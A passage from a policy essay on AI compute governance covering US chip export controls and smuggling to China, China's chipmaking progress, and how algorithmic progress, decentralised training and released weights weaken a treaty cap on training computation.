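Each of these chips is at least as fast as an H100, so together the approved chips have more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. But very few seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that in July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the records mark approved orders for ByteDance, Tencent and others as "not shipped".

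The licences are therefore better evidence of what the United States was willing to allow than of what China received. Officials approved more computing power than smugglers had probably moved in two years, while other officials were prosecuting smugglers. On the same day in December that Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had smuggled Nvidia chips from the United States to China (The Wire China (2026)).

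### The people who enforce the rules

BIS has very few staff to check what happens to exports. At a congressional hearing in early 2026, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that it had only 11 export control officers overseas, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. If each worked 220 days a year, they would work about 2,400 days in total, a sixth of the days that IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2025. They also have to check every other kind of controlled export. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, confirmed to the committee that smuggling was happening and said that more money would pay for more agents, analysts and officers abroad.

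Penalties have grown. Peters said that BIS collected about $278 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with its funding of about $191 million. The biggest recent settlements were with Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machinery and agreed to pay $252 million, and Cadence, which sells chip-design software and agreed to pay $95 million. Neither settlement was about AI chips. Both companies are large, American and have reputations to protect, so they are much easier to fine than a shell company in Bangkok.

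Peters suggested that fines should start at four times the value of an illegal sale. If investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, which is Epoch's guess, such a fine would cost a smuggler the full value of the goods on average. That would wipe out the 28 percent markup in one of Epoch's cases and nearly all of the 106 percent markup in another. A fine of twice the value would still leave the second smuggler a good profit. This calculation assumes the government can collect the fines, and it ignores prison, which probably worries smugglers more.

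By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In the statement, the departments were mainly defending their handling of Megaspeed.

Megaspeed started in 2023 and had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. According to the joint statement, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal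 investigation. Neither department has announced charges, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. They were its first additions to the list since October 2025. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the listing came two weeks after the case became famous through reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed. Senators from both parties criticised the delay. Officials had found enough to justify inspecting the company in mid-2025, so the delay looks more like reluctance than a lack of evidence, although prosecutors sometimes wait to avoid alerting a suspect.

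Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the listing of Megaspeed would have almost no effect, because Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers them worldwide, so Megaspeed should be cut off anyway. Tom's Hardware seems right, at least about the fastest chips.

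### What the controls cost China

Critics of the controls can point out that smugglers brought China more than half as much computing power as it bought legally or made itself. Defenders reply that the United States left many of the gaps open on purpose, and that China still got far less computing power than it wanted.

Epoch's figures put the alleged smuggling cases at about a quarter of what China had obtained legally or produced, which implies a legal and domestic stock of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The median smuggling estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million.

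| China's chips at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips only | 1.2 million | 5–6% |
| With smuggling, low estimate | 1.5 million | 7% |
| With smuggling, median | 1.9 million | 8–9% |
| With smuggling, high estimate | 2.8 million | 13% |
| Median, plus every chip licensed by May 2026 | 2.7 million | 12% |

(The table keeps the world total fixed, on the assumption that somebody else would have bought the smuggled chips. The last row is hypothetical, since hardly any of the licensed chips arrived.)

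Smuggling raised China's share by about half, but from a low level. Epoch notes that the smuggled total was about as much as a single American developer, xAI, had at the time. Epoch did not count chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, so the table leaves them out. If these companies rented several hundred thousand, which is possible given how many chips Southeast Asia imported, they had access to a noticeably larger share of computing power than the table shows.

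The licence applications are the best clue to how much computing power China would have had without any controls, though none of these figures measures it directly. Suppliers asked to send China 3.4 million chips in six months, which would have nearly tripled its stock. Applicants may have inflated their orders because they expected officials to cut them, and the factories might not have been able to make that many. But demand was clearly well above supply, and companies would hardly have paid $82,000 for the computing power of one H100 if they could have bought freely. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives China's inability to manufacture enough AI chips, together with the export controls, as probably the most important reason why Western hardware dominates.

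Officials deliberately left the gaps for renting and licences, and those for the H800 and H20, which they could have restricted sooner. But every administration has tried to stop smuggling, though not very hard, with only 11 officers abroad. The controls are therefore poor evidence that limits on computing power must fail, because they have never been tried with consistent rules, enough inspectors and a government that wanted them to work for more than a year or two at a time. Defenders of such limits still have to explain why the next attempt would escape the same commercial pressure, since Nvidia and its customers will lobby against any rule that reduces their sales.

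The controls have had some success in slowing a rival, but they would be far too weak to enforce the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, under which anyone with more than 16 linked or co-located H100s would have to declare them. Even Epoch's low estimate of smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is about 18,000 times that threshold. If those chips were gathered in one place and run at full speed, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about three hours.

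Chinese law also makes smuggling much easier than it would be if China joined a treaty capping AI chips. Selling a restricted American chip is legal inside China, so dealers advertise online and the United States has to catch each shipment before it arrives. Under a cap, Chinese police could search the dealers' warehouses, but they would also have to find several hundred thousand chips whose owners had deliberately left no record of buying them.

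## Whether a state cut off from AI chips could make its own

A country that could make its own AI chips would not need to smuggle or rent them. No country can make the most advanced chips alone today. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Among the countries cut off from AI chips, only China has a serious chip industry, so its progress is the best evidence of what a determined state could achieve.

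### How companies make an AI chip

Engineers first design the chip by laying out billions of tiny switches called transistors. Factories then use lithography machines to print the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). An EUV machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and guides it with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm.

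The chip factory, or fab, repeats the printing, etching and coating many times to build up the circuit. The industry names each generation of its processes after a length, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, and a smaller number means denser circuits. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor very quickly. The last step, packaging, joins the processor and the memory on a common base.

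| Step | Leaders and their share | Where | Closest Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (most), Google with Broadcom, AMD | United States | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (all) | Netherlands | None selling them yet |
| Fabrication | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron (nearly all) | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
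| Packaging | TSMC (most) | Taiwan | Tongfu and others |

Design is the easiest step to enter because it does not require a factory. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's processors in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. But Google, like Nvidia, has no chip factory and depends on TSMC to make its chips.

### Gwern's case for regulating chip factories

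In *Slowing Moore's Law*, written around 2012, Gwern Branwen argued for regulating chip factories. He was thinking mainly of brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain, which would need much faster hardware than existed then.

His argument is based on cost. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars and employed 130,000 people. Few companies could afford to keep up, and the number making chips fell from twenty at the old 130 nm generation to five at 22 nm.

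Gwern did not expect anyone to evade regulation by building many small factories. Chipmakers cut costs and get better at production by making the same thing in huge quantities, so splitting up production would slow progress. He also thought the factories were too conspicuous to hide and too delicate to run under attack. In December 2010 the power supply to a Toshiba memory factory dipped for 0.07 seconds, and the world's output of that kind of memory fell by 7.5 percent for the quarter.

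The chip industry has concentrated much as Gwern expected, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make the most advanced processors. Costs have risen more slowly than he predicted. He thought a factory might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, but his essay now lists the one TSMC plans for 2028 at a little over $32 billion.

China is the weak point in his argument. When he wrote, every advanced chip factory was within easy reach of American military bases. He expected this to change once China had mature factories, perhaps by 2041, and thought China was unlikely to join a Western plan to restrict such factories.

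His argument also applies better to limits on chip speed than to caps on training. Gwern wanted to stop chips from getting faster, and a country with outdated factories could do little to undermine that. But a training cap sets a fixed amount of computation, which older chips can also reach. A thousand chips with half the speed of an H100 would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 23 days.

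### What China's factories produce

China has plenty of chip designers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes fifteen of them competing for the few advanced production lines at SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity across all products in the third quarter of 2026.

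SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine. Each extra exposure costs money and adds to the risk of spoiling the wafer. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. Specialists who took the chip apart found that its transistors were packed more densely, but that the chip still used power much less efficiently than foreign rivals.

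SMIC makes Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, with the same process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, it gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Large chips make this problem worse. The share that works, called the yield, is roughly:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose one factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.4. On a phone chip of 1 cm², their yields are 90 and 67 percent. On an AI chip of 6 cm², they are 55 and 9 percent. (The true gap is smaller, because makers can switch off a damaged part of a chip and sell the rest.)

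Huawei is still making a lot of chips. It is expected to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and half of them will be Ascend 950s, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in United Daily News' *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. Epoch AI calls the Ascend 950 Huawei's most powerful chip and rates it at about half an H100. If so, Huawei's total output for 2026 would be at most 750,000 H100-equivalents.

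| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's planned output in 2026 | At most 750,000 |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate) | 660,000 |
| Licensed by the United States by May 2026, mostly undelivered | At least 880,000 |
| Google processors shipped by Broadcom in one quarter of 2026 | 2 million |

Huawei might therefore make about as much computing power in one year as smugglers had brought in altogether. But the American licences would have supplied more than Huawei can if companies had used them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips, including some that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, and puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI companies do, came to 2.8 million.

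Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. The Wire China reported a high estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, which Chris McGuire, the former White House official, calculated would equal 5.3 percent of Nvidia's processing power that year. An official estimate was only 200,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to be below 4 percent in 2026, and its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

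China's leading developers use Huawei's chips mostly to run finished models. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to these chips and plans to install at least 160,000 of them, but the business magazine Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies still train on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that the real problem was making enough of them, which he expected to become easier in about five years. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, a more than sixteenfold increase, although they can't freely buy the machines they use.

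### Memory is the tightest bottleneck

The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and the three companies that make nearly all of it complied. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says no Chinese company can yet make it in volume. CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary memory, has sent Chinese chip designers samples of one type, HBM3E. Only 20 to 30 percent of the HBM3E it makes works, against about 70 percent at SK hynix, so it must start nearly three times as many units to get the same number of good ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation.

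CXMT decided to start producing HBM3E despite low yields because China is short of memory, according to Hess (2026) in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports that people who know the company put it three to five years behind the leaders. Huawei says it has its own high-bandwidth memory but won't say who makes it.

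CXMT can afford to keep trying. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because ordinary memory was scarce and expensive. It plans to expand production of advanced memory in 2027. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Chinese memory production will not grow fast enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

China has a prototype EUV machine that can generate EUV light but has not yet produced a working chip, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Engineers in Shenzhen, including several former ASML employees, completed the machine in early 2025 using parts from second-hand lithography equipment. It fills nearly a whole factory floor. The government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

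The light source is one of the hardest parts of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to make. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that a company called Landau Flint showed a prototype at a Shanghai trade fair in 2026, and that the company claims it produces more than 15 watts. A commercial machine needs hundreds of watts. Weaker light requires longer exposures, so a machine with a 15-watt source would print at perhaps a twentieth of the speed of one with a 300-watt source. The company's staff said that production was three to five years away.

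ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV demonstration in 2001 to commercial machines, according to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025). China's engineers should be quicker because they already know which approach works, but they also have to replace the Zeiss mirrors. Analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal think China needs at least ten years to match today's machines. China could plausibly print some chips with EUV by 2030, but hardly enough to supply its AI industry.

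### Controls on chipmaking machines and their gaps

In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. The Netherlands has required a licence for some DUV models since 2023, but Chinese chipmakers still spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number now running in China at more than 300. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion.

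Maintenance is the largest remaining gap in the export controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing its machines. A supplier can therefore weaken a chip factory years after selling it the equipment, which nobody could do to the centrifuges that Khan sold to Iran.

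A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would close this gap. According to *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* in Tom's Hardware, it would ban sales of the better DUV machines to anyone in China and restrict sales and servicing for five named companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the United States claimed authority over their companies' machines.

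The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, as its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML made 29.1 percent of its sales in China in 2025 and expected about 20 percent in 2026. The supply chain is concentrated enough for two or three governments to control it, but the companies in it earn a great deal from China, which the United States wants to cut off.

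China has few domestically made machines to replace its imported ones. A state-owned company in Shanghai has started making immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. At 20 a year, the company would need 15 years to replace the 300 machines from ASML, and its machines are not nearly as good as ASML's.

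### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would make China develop competing technology faster. There is evidence that the existing controls have already had this effect. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, other Chinese chipmakers began to replace their American suppliers. CSIS cites a report that the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full-time on this for two years.

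Huawei also gained customers. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive now puts the company's share of the Chinese market at zero, and Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says that American controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production.

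Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. A 2003 American paper quoted by Gwern already described large Chinese subsidies for chip factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that China wants control of every layer of the technology, from silicon upwards. When Washington offered to sell some Nvidia chips again, Chinese officials privately told companies not to buy them, and the Wall Street Journal reports that vice-premier Ding Xuexiang called users who refused Chinese chips traitors. The Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* quotes observers who say the shift to Chinese chips will continue whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. The Global Times is a state newspaper, but Chinese policy supports their claim.

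The reply explains why the government wanted Chinese chips, but not why companies started buying them. Beijing had subsidised the industry for two decades, yet Alibaba and Tencent bought from Nvidia while they could. The chip controls probably did increase demand for Huawei's products. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory, by contrast, limit how many chips Huawei can make to meet that demand. From 2022 the United States restricted chips fairly tightly while its allies went on selling and servicing DUV machines, which gave Chinese factories both customers and equipment. A government that wanted to slow China's production should have restricted the machines first.

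CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that even strict export controls can at best slow China's efforts to produce a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips.

### Chip factories compared with centrifuge plants

A chip factory is far harder to build than a plant that enriches uranium for a bomb.

| | Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | Leading chip factory |
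|---|---|---|
| Cost | As little as $20 million | Over $9 billion in 2012, about $32 billion by 2028 |
| Electricity | Under 100 kilowatts with modern machines | About 60 megawatts |
| Floor area | About 500 m² | About 37,000 m² of clean rooms at one Intel site |
| Parts in the key machine | Roughly a hundred in an early centrifuge | More than 100,000 in an EUV machine |

A chip factory also has to keep running. A bomb needs a single batch of uranium, whereas a country training AI models needs thousands of chips and must replace them every few years.

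Both technologies depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. People take it with them when they move. VietTimes' *Lương Mạnh Tùng* follows the career of Liang Mong-Song, a Taiwanese engineer who helped develop processes at TSMC, moved to Samsung and then became joint head of SMIC. Chinese recruiters have offered ASML engineers signing bonuses of up to €700,000. Iraq got a centrifuge working in about three years with help from a few Germans, but China still lacks a usable EUV machine after hiring many more specialists over a longer period.

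A factory that only had to make enough chips to break a treaty could be much smaller than a commercial one. About 63 chips the size of an H100 fit on a standard wafer. If a fifth of them worked, each at half the speed of an H100, 1,600 wafers would yield the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. China's advanced lines processed that many wafers in under two days in 2025.

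The obstacles for a small state would be equipment and memory rather than the sheer size of commercial factories. The lithography, etching, coating and measuring machines it would need come from a handful of foreign companies, which know where they delivered them and whose engineers have to visit. It would also need high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to make despite having one of the world's largest memory companies. A country like North Korea has almost no chance of doing all this in secret, and would find it much easier to smuggle finished chips.

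China, by contrast, already has the factories. The 1,600 wafers in the example are about 0.4 percent of its yearly output of advanced wafers, so it could supply a secret project by diverting a little of its normal production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the chip supply chain as narrow enough to monitor, but outsiders could monitor the Chinese part only with China's consent.

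China could also supply other countries, as North Korea did with missiles. Huawei is looking into sales in Malaysia and Egypt. It can't meet demand at home yet and has raised the price of one new chip by 60 percent because of component shortages, so its exports are unlikely to be large for now. If Liang Wenfeng is right that the shortage will ease in about five years, a small country that the United States refuses to supply could then buy chips from China.

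## How better software and scattered hardware weaken a limit

A country that cannot buy or make more AI chips can still get more out of the chips it has. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit fixed in FLOP allows more capable models every year, even if inspectors have counted every chip. Researchers are also learning to spread one training run over many distant sites. A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run, by having a model do more computation while it answers or by copying existing weights.

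Every nuclear bomb needs some minimum amount of plutonium or uranium, because a chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape. Good design can lower that amount only so far, and the IAEA has for decades kept the same "significant quantities", its estimates of the material needed to make a bomb. Centrifuges have improved enormously, but a plant still has to produce about 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the computation needed for a dangerous AI model.

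### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic progress usually means the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If that computation falls threefold each year, a model that takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train this year would take 3 × 10^23 next year and 10^23 the year after. The name is slightly misleading because it also covers gains from better training data.

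The most frequently quoted figure is threefold. Ho and colleagues estimated it in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023, considering only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

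*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold. It merges the results of many standard tests into one ability score for each model, then relates the score to training computation:

ability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k is how much ability a developer gains by using more computation with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that factor is e^1.77, or about 6. The estimate of k is weak because it comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. With k estimated from the second generation alone, the computation needed falls fourfold a year, and with k from the third alone, it falls twentyfold. The full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

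The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up with an ability level already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the computation needed to match a given ability fell sixteenfold a year by one way of averaging and nearly sixtyfold by another. His overall guess is twentyfold, with a range from 2 to 200. Catching up is faster because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The results for single ability levels varied from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. One commenter took this spread as proof that the method was unreliable, but still forecast that the computation needed to match one leading DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

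Most of these figures largely leave out post-training, the later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, because companies publish so little about it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include it and gives a rough estimate that the computation needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Together, the estimates show only that this requirement falls severalfold each year.

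Which rate applies to a cap depends on what the evader wants. Someone trying to reproduce an existing model would benefit from the fast catch-up rate. The lower figures seem more suitable for someone trying to surpass every existing model, who would have no stronger model to learn from. A cap that worked worldwide would also stop the supply of new, stronger models to copy, so evaders could catch up only to the best models already trained.

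### A fixed cap after two years

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At a realistic 40 percent of full speed, the largest undeclared cluster it allows, 16 H100s, would need about five years to do that much computation:

10^24 / (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) = 1.58 × 10^8 seconds

A thousand H100s would need 29 days. If methods improve threefold a year, then after two years the same result would take a ninth of the computation, and the 16 chips would produce it in about seven months. They would use 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the ban's threshold. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of improvement.

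| Yearly improvement | Time 16 H100s would need, two years from now, to match today's 10^24 FLOP model | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough to match it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | Never |
| 2.2-fold | 1 year | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | 7 months | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 51 days | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 18 days | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | 5 days | 1.5 |

The last column uses 10^22 FLOP because the draft requires no oversight below that level. Even at the threefold rate, a model banned on the treaty's first day could be trained without oversight a little over four years later.

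Better software also makes home computers a problem sooner. If methods improved threefold a year, then after three and a half years a single RTX 4090 gaming card could match what 16 H100s can do now, although its small memory would limit it.

This is much less of a problem for a threshold that only triggers duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says computation for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so leading developers stay above the European and Californian thresholds. Smaller developers may reach dangerous abilities without crossing them, but European officials can designate such a model individually.

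### Training across distant sites

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips working on the same training run have to update each other several times a second as the model's weights change. Ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than the cables inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that using the standard method to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data.

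Researchers have found ways to avoid much of that waiting. Broadly, each site trains alone for a while, then sends the others a compressed record of what changed. The results now go beyond laboratory demonstrations.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest run of this kind they know of. Up to 20 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and anyone with the hardware could join. By the usual formula, the run took 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. On standard tests the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

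Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used much less powerful equipment. Most of their 330 contributing machines had consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and no participant ever held the whole model.

| Run | Training computation, FLOP | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | Computing 82% of the time |
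| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 160 B200s at 20 sites | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, the Agora run (2026) | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 63% of the efficiency of H100s in one place |

Each operation also contributes less to training when sites work separately, so the time spent computing overstates how well the method works. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a third. If that pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of an ordinary one.

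Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet at the end of 2025 were about a thousandth the size of the largest ordinary ones. They had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, four times as fast as the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade because volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips, not because the training would fail.

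That is reassuring for a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not for a cap at 10^24. Training Covenant-72B already took almost half the computation the draft treaty would allow. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could in theory have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twenty times the cap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) likewise concludes that developers could exceed the draft's limit using clusters too small to require registration, and calls this a severe challenge for regulation.

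A writer named Mueller, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further, arguing that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all the world's networked computers. The paper describes this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

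The volunteer runs support that view less than they seem to. Their organisers advertised for contributors and published the results, and an illegal project would find it hard to recruit strangers that way. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so the draft treaty would have required every participant in Covenant-72B to declare its chips. Pluralis-8B is a more difficult case for the treaty, because its consumer cards would have been exempt even though the run was more than twice the size above which a run needs approval. A government that secretly owned many small clusters would be even harder to stop, since it would not need volunteers.

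Large companies, unlike the volunteers, might split up their training to avoid having to find enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats the two groups separately because the companies would link a few enormous data centres instead of thousands of small machines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build larger single sites first. Inspectors would have little trouble finding any of these buildings, so a law would only need to add up the computation across all of them.

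### Computation spent on running a model

A cap on training computation does not cover the computation a model uses afterwards. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, get better results by using more computation at that stage. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. The gain also requires some extra training, but much of the computation shifts from the developer's training run to when the model is used.

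The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, because Scher and colleagues do not think those models are dangerous enough to forbid. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, accepts in *The Closing Window* (2026) that this might have to change. If heavier use made a permitted model dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. That would be a much bigger job, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

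One consolation, according to Barnett, is that a model that became dangerous only when it used a very large amount of computation would need a large cluster, where the treaty would already have inspectors. This doesn't help if the model can do AI research, because it could then find better training methods without any forbidden training run.

### Published and stolen weights

Someone who has a finished model's weights does not need to repeat the training. Barnett puts the weights of the best openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so a cluster within the draft treaty's limit could load such a model.

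Published models also let people start with more training computation than the treaty would permit for a new model. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24, which is five times the cap. Anyone can download either model and train it further. The draft would limit that further training to 10^23 FLOP, but the limit would be hard to enforce because 16 unmonitored H100s could do that much in six months.

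Stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it, except that a government may not know about the theft. If only a few people had copies, police might still stop the spread, but they could never be sure they had found every copy. Barnett says nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted a model. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the developer is better placed than any outside thief to keep one.

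A training cap can therefore prevent new models from being trained, but it cannot remove those that already exist. If governments waited until someone had trained a model they considered too dangerous to use, they would have to control every cluster big enough to run it. Scattered chips and better software both make that harder.

### Lowering the cap

The most direct remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve, which the draft treaty allows its members to do. To keep the permitted models equally capable, they would have to divide the cap by the rate of progress every year. If methods improve threefold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 4.1 × 10^21 after five years, less than half of today's threshold for any oversight. One H100 could perform that much computation in four months. After ten years the cap would be about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which the same chip could perform in half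 a day.

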